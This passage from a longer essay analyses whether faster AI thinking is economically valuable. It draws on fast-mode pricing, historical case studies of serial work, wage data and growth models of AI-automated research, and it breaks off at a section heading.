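|---|---|
| Batch processing | $20 |
| Finished within 8 hours | $24 |
| Finished within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

From March, the most expensive service will cost twelve times as much as the cheapest for text from the same model. The discounts suggest that plenty of work isn't urgent. A customer who takes the eight-hour offer on a million tokens saves $16, so avoiding the possible delay must be worth less than that to them.

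### The break-even value of an hour

A customer can compare these prices with the value of the time saved. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the standard speed of Anthropic's Opus 5 as 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a task that needs a million output tokens would take 5.3 hours. At 2.5 times that speed it would take 2.1 hours, so fast mode saves 3.2 hours. For the same task, fast mode on Fable 5.2 costs an extra $40. If Fable 5.2 runs at a similar speed, fast mode is worth buying when saving an hour is worth more than about $13.

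The table repeats the calculation for other offers. It assumes that standard speed is the same for every offer and that Ultrafast is eight times as fast, the maximum speedup OpenAI advertised for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

| Offer | Extra cost | Hours saved | Break-even value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 fast, February 2026 | $125 | 3.2 | $40 |
| Opus 4.8 fast, May 2026 | $25 | 3.2 | $8 |
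| Fable 5.2 fast | $40 | 3.2 | $13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, now | $80 | 4.6 | $17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $200 | 4.6 | $43 |

For someone choosing between fast mode and Ultrafast, only the differences in price and time matter. From March, Ultrafast will cost $160 more and save about another 1.4 hours, or around $110 for each extra hour saved. The last hours saved are the most expensive, as in Scherer's laboratory.

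These figures leave out input tokens, which also cost more in the faster modes. Anthropic says that a customer who switches to fast mode partway through a conversation pays the full fast-mode price for everything in it so far. For a conversation of 500,000 tokens with Fable 5.2, that is $8, not counting any new output.

The length of the task doesn't affect the break-even value, because doubling the length doubles both the extra cost and the hours saved. Time spent waiting for tools doesn't affect it either, since fast mode leaves that time unchanged. But the break-even value rises sharply with the number of agents working at the same time. If ten agents each write a million tokens in parallel, fast mode costs $400 more and still saves only 3.2 hours, so the break-even value rises to $127 an hour.

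Fast mode can add millions of dollars to the cost of the largest projects. The agents that produced the Navier–Stokes proof wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. At today's list price for GPT-6.2 Astra, fast mode would have added $5.2 million. If the whole run had gone 2.5 times as fast, the proof would have arrived 53 hours sooner, at nearly $100,000 per hour saved. Mathematicians had already waited about 90 years, so the only obvious reason to pay that much would have been to beat a rival who was close to a proof.

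For a single agent, $13 an hour is well below the cost of a programmer's time, so fast mode is well worth the price if the programmer would otherwise sit and watch. If the programmer can do something else, or start the task before going home, the time saved may be worth nothing. Anthropic likewise recommends that customers use fast mode for live debugging, quick rounds of changes and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone.

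### Why prices are weak evidence of demand

The price of fast mode fell by two thirds between February and May, and the value of customers' time is very unlikely to have fallen that much. Lower costs, competition or a decision to attract more users could each explain the cut. OpenAI's temporary price for Ultrafast, which doubles in March, also partly reflects marketing.

Prices also reflect the supply of chips. *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek began in August to charge twice as much during busy weekday hours. Customers who pay the higher price get the same model when demand is high, with no promise of extra speed.

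Some customers may be paying for reliability. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises large companies that GPT-5.6 Sol will have 99.9% availability and generate more than 80 tokens per second almost all the time. A business whose product depends on the model might buy that guarantee even if the average standard speed were fast enough.

The number of customers who pay for fast modes would be better evidence than list prices, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish it. A list price shows only that the seller expects some customers to think the service is worth at least that much, not how many there are or how much more they would have paid. Both companies have extended their fast modes to newer models, which suggests that enough customers buy them to make them worth running. Individuals can get Ultrafast only on a plan that costs $500 a month, according to PyTorchKR's *ChatGPT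 Pro 3단계 개편 정리* (2026), and using it exhausts the plan's allowance sooner.

Companies advertise speed for uses involving people or events that won't wait. When OpenAI previewed Ultrafast in August, its examples included diagnosing an outage in progress, answering a caller without a long pause, and helping shoppers before they abandoned their carts. The trading firm Jane Street, one of the first customers, said the speed helped its developers stay focused while working alongside the model.

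Most of the visible demand is therefore for removing a person's wait of seconds or hours. This benefit is real but limited, because once a model answers faster than its user can read, more speed saves that user almost no time. The price of fast mode is weak evidence of what anyone would pay to have a chain of reasoning that would take a person ten years finished in a month.

### Quality or speed

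Demand for speed might run out early if buyers have a better use for the computing power. As models improve, people give them larger and more complex problems, and may accept slower answers if they are better. Many people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, for example, although it was slower. On this view, AI systems that make the most important decisions, such as those a chief executive makes, would end up taking a tenth to a hundredth of the time people take, and for some decisions they might even take longer than people. These fractions are a guess, and nobody has derived them from data.

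Discounting supports the preference for quality over speed. If a decision has $100 million at stake, delaying the money by a day costs about $13,700 at 5% interest. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $1 million, which justifies a delay of up to 73 days. A sensible buyer will therefore wait a long time for slightly better judgement, unless the opportunity is disappearing or a rival is close.

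A faster mind can use its speed to improve its work instead of finishing sooner. A model running at ten times the speed can answer in a tenth of the time, or it can take the full time and use the extra steps to check its work and explore alternatives. Extra speed therefore never makes the same model's best available answer worse, and the buyer can decide how much of that speed to use for an earlier finish.

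This works only while longer thinking still helps. Beyond that point, the buyer would do better with a more capable model, which is usually slower. A buyer with a fixed budget and deadline may therefore have to choose between running a large model for a few steps and a small model for many.

OpenAI's customers face a choice much like this. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper and less capable model, costs $30 per million output tokens on Ultrafast until the end of February, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 at standard speed. For similar money, a buyer can get the better model or the faster one. If OpenAI published how customers divide between the two, those figures would be some of the best evidence in this dispute.

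AI companies also face this choice when they design models. In *The Sol Also Rises*, mtslive speculates that OpenAI designed GPT-5.6 Sol to fit Cerebras's very fast chips, and calls this "an enormous bet on the value of speed". mtslive adds that early users found Sol persistent and reliable but less naturally intelligent than Anthropic's Fable 5. By October, better hardware had made it possible to buy more of both speed and intelligence, and OpenAI was also selling an Ultrafast version of its larger model, GPT-6 Astra.

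The two sides of the argument are partly measuring different things. The prediction of 10 to 100 times human speed is about latency, the time until a decision arrives. The reply is about serial speed, which determines how much thinking fits into that time. Suppose a committee needs 200 hours to reach a decision, and an AI system reaches one 100 times faster, in two hours. If the system's serial speed is 1,000 times human speed, it does the equivalent of 2,000 hours of human thinking in those two hours, ten times as much as the committee.

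Buyers could therefore be content with decisions that arrive only 100 times sooner and still want minds that think far faster than that. The argument that buyers prefer quality is convincing about how long they will wait for an important answer. It is much less convincing about how much thinking speed they will pay for, because on some problems a faster mind can use the same wait to take more steps and reach a better answer.

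## Which valuable tasks need long chains of thought

Nobody appears to have published a census of tasks by serial depth, so any figure for how much valuable work needs long chains of thought is an estimate. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists nearly 19,000 tasks and how often workers do them. But Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) that neither it nor any other public dataset even records how long each instance of a task takes.

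To do the count properly, researchers would draw a random sample of jobs, weighted by pay, and follow each piece of work from start to finish. They would record the total hours, which steps needed which earlier results, the hours on the longest chain, any handovers, the time spent waiting, and what the customer would have paid to have the work a week sooner. They would also ask a second group to look for a better way to divide the work, because the length of the observed chain is only an upper limit on the depth the work requires.

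### A three-part test

Without a census, one can at least ask whether a particular task would repay a faster mind. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The task is deep, so it would still take a long time if plenty of capable people shared it.
2. Little of that time is waiting.
3. Finishing sooner pays, by more than the extra speed costs.

Suppose a well-staffed team needs 100 days for its longest chain of thinking and another 20 days of waiting. If the team thinks ten times as fast, it finishes in 30 days instead of 120. If each day saved is worth $10,000, the speedup is worth up to $900,000, but it is worth nothing if the customer can't use the result before day 120.

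Drug development fails the second part of the test. High-frequency trading passes the third part, but mainly for the firm that wins. The five cases below are less obvious.

| Case | Time taken | Deep? | Little waiting? | Does finishing sooner pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Fermat's last theorem | 8 years | Yes | Mostly | Hardly, in money |
| Specifications for OS/360 | 10 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
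| Google's first AI chip | 15 months | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preparing *United States v. Google* | 35 months | Partly | No | For one side |
| Intel's exit from memory chips | 3 years | No | No | Yes |

### Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles of Princeton set out to prove enough of that conjecture. According to Nautilus, he worked on it for seven years in the attic of his home. According to the Abel Prize (2016) biography, he confided only in his wife. In Plus Magazine, Wiles says he mentioned the problem to a few people at first, but it drew so much attention that he decided to work in private. He announced a proof on 23 June 1993.

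Most of this work happened in sequence. Wiles spent years on one approach, gave it up in 1991 for a newer method, and then had to extend that method to his problem. The checking was much easier to divide. Six referees each took a part of the manuscript, and within about two months one of them, Nick Katz, had asked a question that exposed a gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it, partly with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. He found the solution in September 1994 by combining the failed method with the one he had abandoned.

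Wiles's eight years of work, at 1,800 hours a year, come to about 14,000 hours of thought, which a mind at 100 times human speed could complete in a month. But the method Wiles took up in 1991 came from other mathematicians. If he had started in 1986 at 100 times the speed, he would have needed that method in under three weeks, and would then have had to invent it himself or wait nearly five years for it. So some of the time counted here as thinking was spent waiting for other people's ideas.

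The eight years Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem are an upper limit on the proof's serial depth, since he chose to work alone and nobody knows how long an open group would have taken. How long the thinking took determined when he finished, but hardly anyone would have paid to get the proof sooner. The main cash prize for it was worth about $50,000.

### The specifications for OS/360

Most of the programmers on a large program can't start until it has an architecture, which describes what the parts do and how they fit together. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks described how IBM wrote the specifications for OS/360. The manager of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers, who would otherwise have had nothing to do, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They also took ten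 months, and he estimated that the inconsistencies in their design added a year to the debugging.

Assigning 150 programmers instead of ten architects to write the specifications saved no time. The programmers could write separate chapters at the same time, but decisions about the system's basic concepts affected every chapter, and people who made those decisions separately produced parts that didn't fit together. Ten architects working at ten times the speed could have finished in about a month, so the 150 programmers would have started nine months sooner.

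OS/360 is the only one of the five cases that clearly passes the whole test. The work needed little beyond documents and discussion, the finishing date depended on how long the thinking took, and many expensive people were waiting for the result. However, the evidence is one manager's recollection, and he couldn't compare the project with another run of it. Even a faster architect also can't learn how customers will use a system until they have it, so later versions of the same program involve more waiting.

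### Google's first AI chip

Google's engineers designed, verified, built and installed the first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks, in 15 months, which was very fast for a new chip. Google had good reason to hurry. Norman Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the company had been projected to need twice as many data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day.

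The engineers had to settle the overall design before describing its circuits in detail, and finish that description before sending it to the factory. Verification, which means checking that the circuits do what the designers intended, is much easier to do in parallel. A company can run thousands of simulated tests at once on separate computers, and different engineers can check different blocks. Some of the work is still serial, because fixing one fault often reveals another that the first had hidden.

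Manufacturing and testing the chips limited how soon the project could finish. If these physical steps took four of the 15 months, which is plausible for a chip of that kind, instant thought would have made the project less than four times as fast. The speedup would have been smaller still because the engineers would also have had to wait for their simulations to run.

Faster thinking might save more time on chip projects by allowing extra checks that avoid some repeat manufacturing runs. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version. Each further version typically adds months.

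### *United States v. Google*

On 20 October 2020, the US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search. About two months later, the judge set the trial for 12 September 2023, and it began on schedule. Faster thinking by either side's lawyers would not have moved the date.

Some of the preparation was sequential. Lawyers had to decide what to prove before they knew which documents to ask for, they questioned witnesses about the documents' contents, and each side's experts replied to the other's reports. But most of the hours in a case like this go into reading, which is easy to divide among people. A hundred lawyers can read a million documents in about a hundredth of the time one lawyer would need, though something is lost when a clue in one pile explains something in another.

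The court's timetable affects how long a case takes more than the amount of thinking does. The US government's monopoly case against Microsoft went to trial in 1998, five months after it was filed, because the judge wanted it to move quickly and allowed each side only 12 witnesses. Finishing sooner may also hurt one of the parties, since a company that expects to lose gains from every month it can carry on as before.

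The judge's own work fits the test better. He heard closing arguments in early May 2024 and issued a ruling of nearly 300 pages on 5 August. One person had to reach a consistent view of the whole record, and after closing arguments he needed little from anyone else. The entire industry waited about three months for his decision.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel started out making memory chips, but by the early 1980s Japanese companies were beating it in that market. Andy Grove, then Intel's president, dates the slump to mid-1984 and his decisive conversation with the chief executive, Gordon Moore, to mid-1985, in a passage from his memoir that Rise With Drew reproduces. Intel told its staff of the decision on 10 October 1985, according to The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*. The company didn't leave the memory business until mid-1986, and it took another year to return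 to profit.

Intel's delay in leaving the memory chip business was expensive, since the company lost more than $170 million in 1986, but little of the delay was spent on a chain of reasoning. In a short conversation, according to the account reproduced by Westside Toastmasters, Grove asked what a new chief executive would do, and Moore answered "without hesitation" that he would get the company out of memory chips. The delay came first from reluctance to abandon the product the two men had built the company on, and then from dealing with factories, staff and customers. Intel could have divided the analysis of its options among several teams. A faster mind might have asked Grove's question earlier, but so might an outsider thinking at ordinary speed.

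Intel seems fairly typical in this respect. *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision* (Hickson 1986) drew on interviews about 150 strategic decisions, which took from a month to four years, and usually about 12 months. Disruptions and interruptions lengthened most of them. More detailed evidence is hard to get, partly because top managers rarely agree to long surveys, as *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* notes.

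Chief executives also have little time for long chains of thought. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria had the assistants of 27 chief executives record their time in 15-minute blocks. According to a summary by MGMA, an association of medical practice managers, the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings. Citizen Digital's *How successful CEOs manage their time* reports that they were alone for the other 28%. Associations Now (2018) reports that 59% of the time alone came in blocks of an hour or less, which leaves about seven hours a week in longer blocks. Over a year, an executive who used all of those hours for one decision would spend roughly 350 hours on it, or nine ordinary working weeks.

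### What people are paid to do

Five cases can't show how common such work is, but data on pay and task length give a rough idea. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers 155 million American jobs, with total pay of about $10.8 trillion. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers how long they would need for each of 12,078 examples of text-based work (*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, 2026). The table combines the two datasets.

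| Occupations | Share of US pay | Average length of a task (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 15% | 16.8 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 10% | 3.8 |
| Business and finance | 9% | 13.7 |
| Computing and mathematics | 6% | 20.2 |
| Teaching and libraries | 6% | 7.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 3% | 21.3 |
| Law | 2% | 10.1 |
| Science | 1% | 16.3 |

A few very long tasks raise these averages. Across all occupations, the mean was 10.6 hours but the median was only 2.75, and a tenth of the tasks took 25 hours or more.

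GDPval, the set of office tasks Cerebras used to compare model speeds, has the same pattern. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. The median task takes 4 hours and is worth $147 at typical wages. The mean is 8.6 hours and $391, and the longest task takes 605 hours.

Tasks that take a working day or longer account for 59% to 82% of the hours in GDPval, though they are a quarter of the tasks. This range comes from the published quartiles and the mean of 8.6 hours. A quarter of the tasks take up to 2 hours, a quarter take 2 to 4, a quarter take 4 to 8, and the rest take 8 or more. If every task in the first three groups were as long as its group allows, those groups would contribute (2 + 4 + 8)/4 = 3.5 hours to the mean, which gives the 59%. If every task in them were as short as possible, they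 would contribute about 1.6 hours, which gives the 82%.

Professionals may still spend most of their time on shorter tasks, because the experts chose representative pieces of work, and a two-day report may come up once a month while half-hour jobs come up every day. To estimate how working time is divided among tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, then calculated lengths that would fit O*NET's frequencies into a seven-hour day. Tasks that AI could greatly speed up make up 37% of an actuary's task list but an estimated 89% of the working time. For massage therapists, tasks that AI could help with make up 44% of the list but an estimated 16% of the time.

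Even good estimates of this kind would miss long problems. A programmer who spends every day for a month on one fault would probably report doing that task daily, so the method would count the month as about twenty separate short tasks. Studies of attention have a similar gap. The office workers Gloria Mark studied switched activities after about 11 minutes on average, but that figure doesn't show how many of those stretches were spent on the same problem.

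Mertens and colleagues come closest to measuring depth directly. They assume that tasks contain critical steps, any of which can ruin the result, and that longer tasks have more of them. An AI model's success rate should then fall faster with task length in occupations where the steps of longer tasks depend more on one another. On average it fell only slightly, by about 6.6 percentage points for a task ten times as long. The fall was fairly steep in engineering and computing, as one might expect, but there was no clear fall in law, and the steepest fall was in personal care and service, where tasks averaged under three hours.

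Taken literally, the slopes imply that chains of thought grow faster with task length in hairdressers' paperwork than in engineers' calculations. The slope probably reflects many other differences between occupations, such as how strictly people judge the work. Even in theory, it measures only how quickly chains grow with task length, so two occupations with the same slope could have chains of very different lengths. Mertens and colleagues present the link between slope and chain growth as one possible interpretation of their results, and it is too uncertain to use in an estimate.

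### A rough estimate

Multiplying four numbers gives an estimate of the share of pay that goes to deep, self-contained thinking that takes one person a working day or more. All four numbers are assumptions, and only the first and third have much data to support them.

The first is the share of pay in occupations where such work is common. Business and finance, computing, engineering, science and law together account for 21% of American pay. Leaving out business and finance lowers this to 11%, while adding management to all five raises it to 36%.

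The second is the share of their time these workers spend on self-contained thinking rather than meetings, messages and routine work. The middle figure of 40% is a guess. The third is how much of that thinking belongs to tasks that take a day or more. GDPval suggests 59% to 82%, but the middle figure is lower because short tasks come up more often. The fourth is how much of the work in those long tasks lies on the longest chain. This could be a tenth or less for jobs like checking contracts and nearly all for jobs like tracing a fault.

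| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Estimate if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pay in these occupations | 11% | 21% | 36% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| Share of their time in self-contained thinking | 25% | 40% | 60% | 1.3% to 3.2% |
| Share of that time in tasks of a day or more | 30% | 50% | 80% | 1.3% to 3.4% |
| Share of those hours on the longest chain | 10% | 50% | 80% | 0.4% to 3.4% |

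The middle figures give 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2% of pay, which is a little over $200 billion a year in the United States. Setting every assumption low gives less than 0.1%, and setting every one high gives 14%. All four assumptions are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 0.3% to 5%.

The last assumption affects the estimate most. Going from its low value to its high one multiplies the estimate by eight, compared with about two and a half to three for each of the others. It is also the one assumption the datasets don't cover, so better figures on wages or hours would hardly narrow the range. Researchers could learn more by mapping the steps of a few hundred long tasks and recording which steps had to wait for others.

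The estimate also depends on the definition of "long." Only about 1% of the tasks Mertens and colleagues collected took more than five days, so counting only chains that last months would make the estimate much lower.

The 2% accounts for depth and, roughly, for waiting, since self-contained tasks involve little waiting. It leaves out the third part of the test, and for much deep work, no one would pay to have it finished sooner. On the other hand, wages can be far below the value of the work. The ten architects who asked to design OS/360 earned a small part of the project's wages, but finishing their work a month earlier could have brought everyone else's work forward. The wage survey also excludes the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, including many senior lawyers.

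### Why pay is a biased guide

Employers design jobs for people who think at human speed. A 40-year career contains about 70,000 working hours, so no one person can complete a longer chain of thought, and few employers would pay for even a tenth of that time before seeing a result. Andrew Wiles could spend eight years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because he had a secure post, and he published older results a little at a time to hide what he was doing. People seldom start tasks that would take even longer unless they can divide them or hand them over. Long tasks that can't be divided or handed over therefore receive almost no pay, however valuable the results would be.

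A task that needs a long chain of steps can look worthless until someone can finish it in time to be useful, as weather forecasting once did. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a forecast he had calculated by hand from the equations of physics. It covered six hours of weather in part of Europe, took him about six weeks to work out, and was badly wrong. The calculation moves forward in small time steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so a person working by hand finishes long after the weather has happened. Once computers could finish before the weather arrived, governments began paying for forecasts every day. An economist looking at wages in 1922 might have concluded that such forecasts had no value, because nobody earned a living from them.

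The datasets make this bias stronger. Mertens and colleagues needed tasks they could describe in about 150 words and a model could complete in 700. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires communication with other people or extensive unwritten knowledge. Neither dataset could include a task like proving Fermat's last theorem.

The opposite error is to count a task as deep because nobody has yet found a way to divide it. Richardson's calculation could be partly divided, with different people working on different regions within each time step. He estimated that 64,000 people could keep up with the world's weather. Protein folding is a more striking example. It is one of the long serial computations that Gwern would run in the time chamber, but AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, usually predicts the final shape well without simulating the folding. Studying how a protein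 folds still requires the long simulation, but most biologists wanted only the shape.

Mathematics may be changing in the same way. The Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, so hard proofs may be easier to divide among many workers than the experience of one mathematician working alone suggests.

These two errors have different limits. Finding ways to divide existing tasks can lower the estimate from 2% of pay to nothing, but no further. Nobody knows how many of the tasks that people don't attempt would be worth doing, so these could add very little or much more than 2%. The best evidence would come from what customers do with faster AI models. The pay data are a reasonable guide if customers mostly finish their old tasks sooner, but they have missed much of the demand if customers start taking on problems that would have occupied a person for decades.

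## Faster researchers and the pace of discovery

Scientists earn only about 1% of American pay, but other people can go on using a discovery for decades. Growth economists therefore treat research separately from other work, usually with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, restates it for research on AI. With L researchers, it is

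dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast that level rises, and δ is a constant. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find, which means that doubling the level of technology less than doubles the rate of improvement, and the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year. λ, the parallelisation exponent, determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

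### A thousand copies or a thousandfold speed-up

λ is below 1 partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. When Terence Tao and James Maynard independently found the same method for studying gaps between primes, the second discovery added little. Many steps also have to wait for earlier ones, and extra researchers can't start on them any sooner.

Estimates of λ are poor. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* but say they know of no good evidence. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Gote and colleagues' results for open-source software teams imply a λ of 0.49 to 0.64, but writing software is only part of research, and those figures may exaggerate how much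 output is lost when people work together.

If everyone in a laboratory thinks k times as fast, the laboratory does k years of research in one calendar year, which multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation by k. Having n times as many researchers multiplies it only by n^λ.

| λ | Gain from 1,000 times as many researchers | Staff increase that matches a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times | 2,200 times |
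| 0.4 | 16 times | 320 times |
| 0.6 | 63 times | 46 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 27 times |

If λ is 0.4, 1,000 copies of every researcher would do 16 years of the laboratory's work in a year. The original staff working 1,000 times faster would do 1,000 years of it, if nothing else held them back. In both cases, ideas would get harder to find as the work progressed.

λ also affects which is the better buy at today's prices. AI companies usually charge double per token for up to 2.5 times the speed, so an hour of a fast agent costs five times as much as an hour of a standard one. To speed up research by the same 2.5 times with copies, a laboratory would need ten agents for each original one if λ is 0.4, but fewer than five if it is 0.6. The fast agent is cheaper when λ is below about 0.57, which is in the middle of the plausible range. This comparison assumes that the agents spend nearly all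 their time thinking.

The equation is less reliable for a single project. A power of L grows without bound as L increases, but a project's serial depth limits how much copies can speed it up. Copies help more across a whole field, where they can spread out over many projects.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. SlowCorp has less time and fewer, less talented people. AutomatedCorp's researchers are all AI systems. All three companies try to improve the algorithms behind AI, and each has the same total computing, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

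| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | typical for a leading AI company | mixed, including some of the world's best | all equal to the world's best 100 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

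AutomatedCorp's 50 years fit into one calendar year because its researchers work 50 times as fast as people. A factor of three comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from sharing information more easily and handing simple tasks to weaker models, so their serial speed would be less than 17 times that of a person. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine the company using a fifth of its computing power to run the researchers, about ten H100s for each.

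SlowCorp looks badly handicapped. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies the available time by 50, just as the first step did. It also multiplies the staff by 50 instead of five, and raises their ability. So anyone who expects a tenfold difference from the first step should expect at least about as much from the second. The essay's best guess for the second step is a 20-fold difference. Someone who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster than NormalCorp has to explain why the second step would matter so much less than the first, or accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

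The extra staff in the second step compensate for duplicated effort. Five times as many people with λ at 0.7 and 50 times as many with λ at 0.3 each multiply effective thinking by a little over three. AutomatedCorp therefore has about 160 times as much effective thinking as NormalCorp, before counting ability. A guess of 20 times is far lower, so it already includes a large slowdown from a shortage of computing.

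### Does speeding up help as much as slowing down hurts?

The argument depends on symmetry between the two steps, and Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why it might fail.

People take time to get started, so a year of work may be worth more than 50 separate weeks. The essay suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to allow for this. It adds that 50 years may also be worth more than 50 times one year, because people lose less time to starting up and switching tasks. But it concedes that being cut to a week probably hurts people more than being given 50 years helps them. That makes SlowCorp look worse for a reason that gives little evidence about faster minds.

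The steps may also be asymmetric in ability. SlowCorp loses its best people but keeps typical ones, while AutomatedCorp brings everyone up to the level of the best. If a few brilliant researchers produce most of the progress, SlowCorp's loss could be larger than AutomatedCorp's gain. Greenblatt and Lifland could have made the steps match by giving AutomatedCorp a few researchers far better than any human, but they wanted to keep the example within human ability.

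The most serious difficulty is that NormalCorp may have a sensible balance between thinking and computing, which both of the other companies upset. The essay compares this to a wheat farm, which would produce much less with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much if the amount of land stayed the same.

Economists measure how far one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If thinking L and computing K matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is

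(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, computing stays fixed and only the amount of thinking changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with a fiftieth of the thinking | Output with 50 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/26 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1/7 | 7 times |
| 2 | 1/3 | 16 times |

The two effects are symmetrical only when the elasticity is 1. When it is lower, losing thinking does much more harm than adding the same amount does good, as with the farm's water. A strong feeling that SlowCorp would be crippled is therefore weaker evidence that AutomatedCorp would be fast than it first appears, because the low elasticity that would cripple SlowCorp would also limit AutomatedCorp's gains.

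Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI companies are at such a special point. Research computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and the field has kept making progress. Companies also can't buy much faster employees at any price, so their spending on staff is weak evidence of what faster staff would be worth. These are reasonable replies, but the growth in computing took over a decade, and researchers changed their methods along the way. AutomatedCorp would have 2,500 times less computing per researcher almost at once.

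The essay also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as much computing power. They could compare the same three companies and wonder whether thinking at human speed would help them much. If people can't tell whether they are in a similar position, they have no reason to think that the benefits of speed run out just above the human level. This is a good argument against assuming a limit without evidence, but researchers may be able to find out whether people are in that position by measuring how progress responds to extra thinking. The essay itself says that experiments could settle the question.

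### Thirty researchers at thirty times the speed

In a study for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden try to quantify a similar scenario. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the total amount of thinking rises 900-fold. Computing power stays fixed, and people never pause the work to check it or catch up.

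One of their methods for estimating the initial speed-up treats faster thinking separately from extra copies. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and computing and gives them equal weight, so progress rises with the square root of effective thinking. It also applies a λ of 0.6 to the extra copies.

| Change | Effect on the pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 30 times as many researchers | 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times |
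| 30 times the speed | 30^0.5 = 5.5 times |
| Both | 15 times |

Speed therefore contributes about twice as much as the number of copies. By the same formula, a company that used the entire 900-fold increase in thinking for extra copies would progress 7.7 times as fast, compared with 30 times as fast if it used the entire increase for speed.

Other methods gave different answers. Guesses from five AI researchers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, and questions about separate sources of improvement led to an estimate of 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They chose lower values partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

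Progress after this jump depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Software here means everything that improves AI except more computing, including algorithms and training data. A doubling in quality is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. If r is above 1, each doubling adds enough research effort to make the next one faster. If r is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the researchers' abilities. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and lower r as software approaches its limits.

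Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p combines λ with the importance of thinking and has a median of 0.3. Software has recently doubled about every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. With p at its median and r at 1.2, the next doubling takes about 3% less time.

With all the inputs at their medians, a doubling never takes less than about ten days, and progress starts to slow within three months. The first year contains about 26 doublings instead of the usual four, which amounts to six and a half years of software progress. Since the study attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing, this is a little over three years of AI progress overall. Most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump, so how many copies a company runs and how fast they think matter a great deal. The feedback between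 better software and better researchers, for which the model is famous, adds only a little.

Different inputs give very different results. Across many random combinations of inputs, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. Their largest uncertainty is how far software can improve. They guess that it could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient after AI takes over the research.

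### Whether computing is the bottleneck

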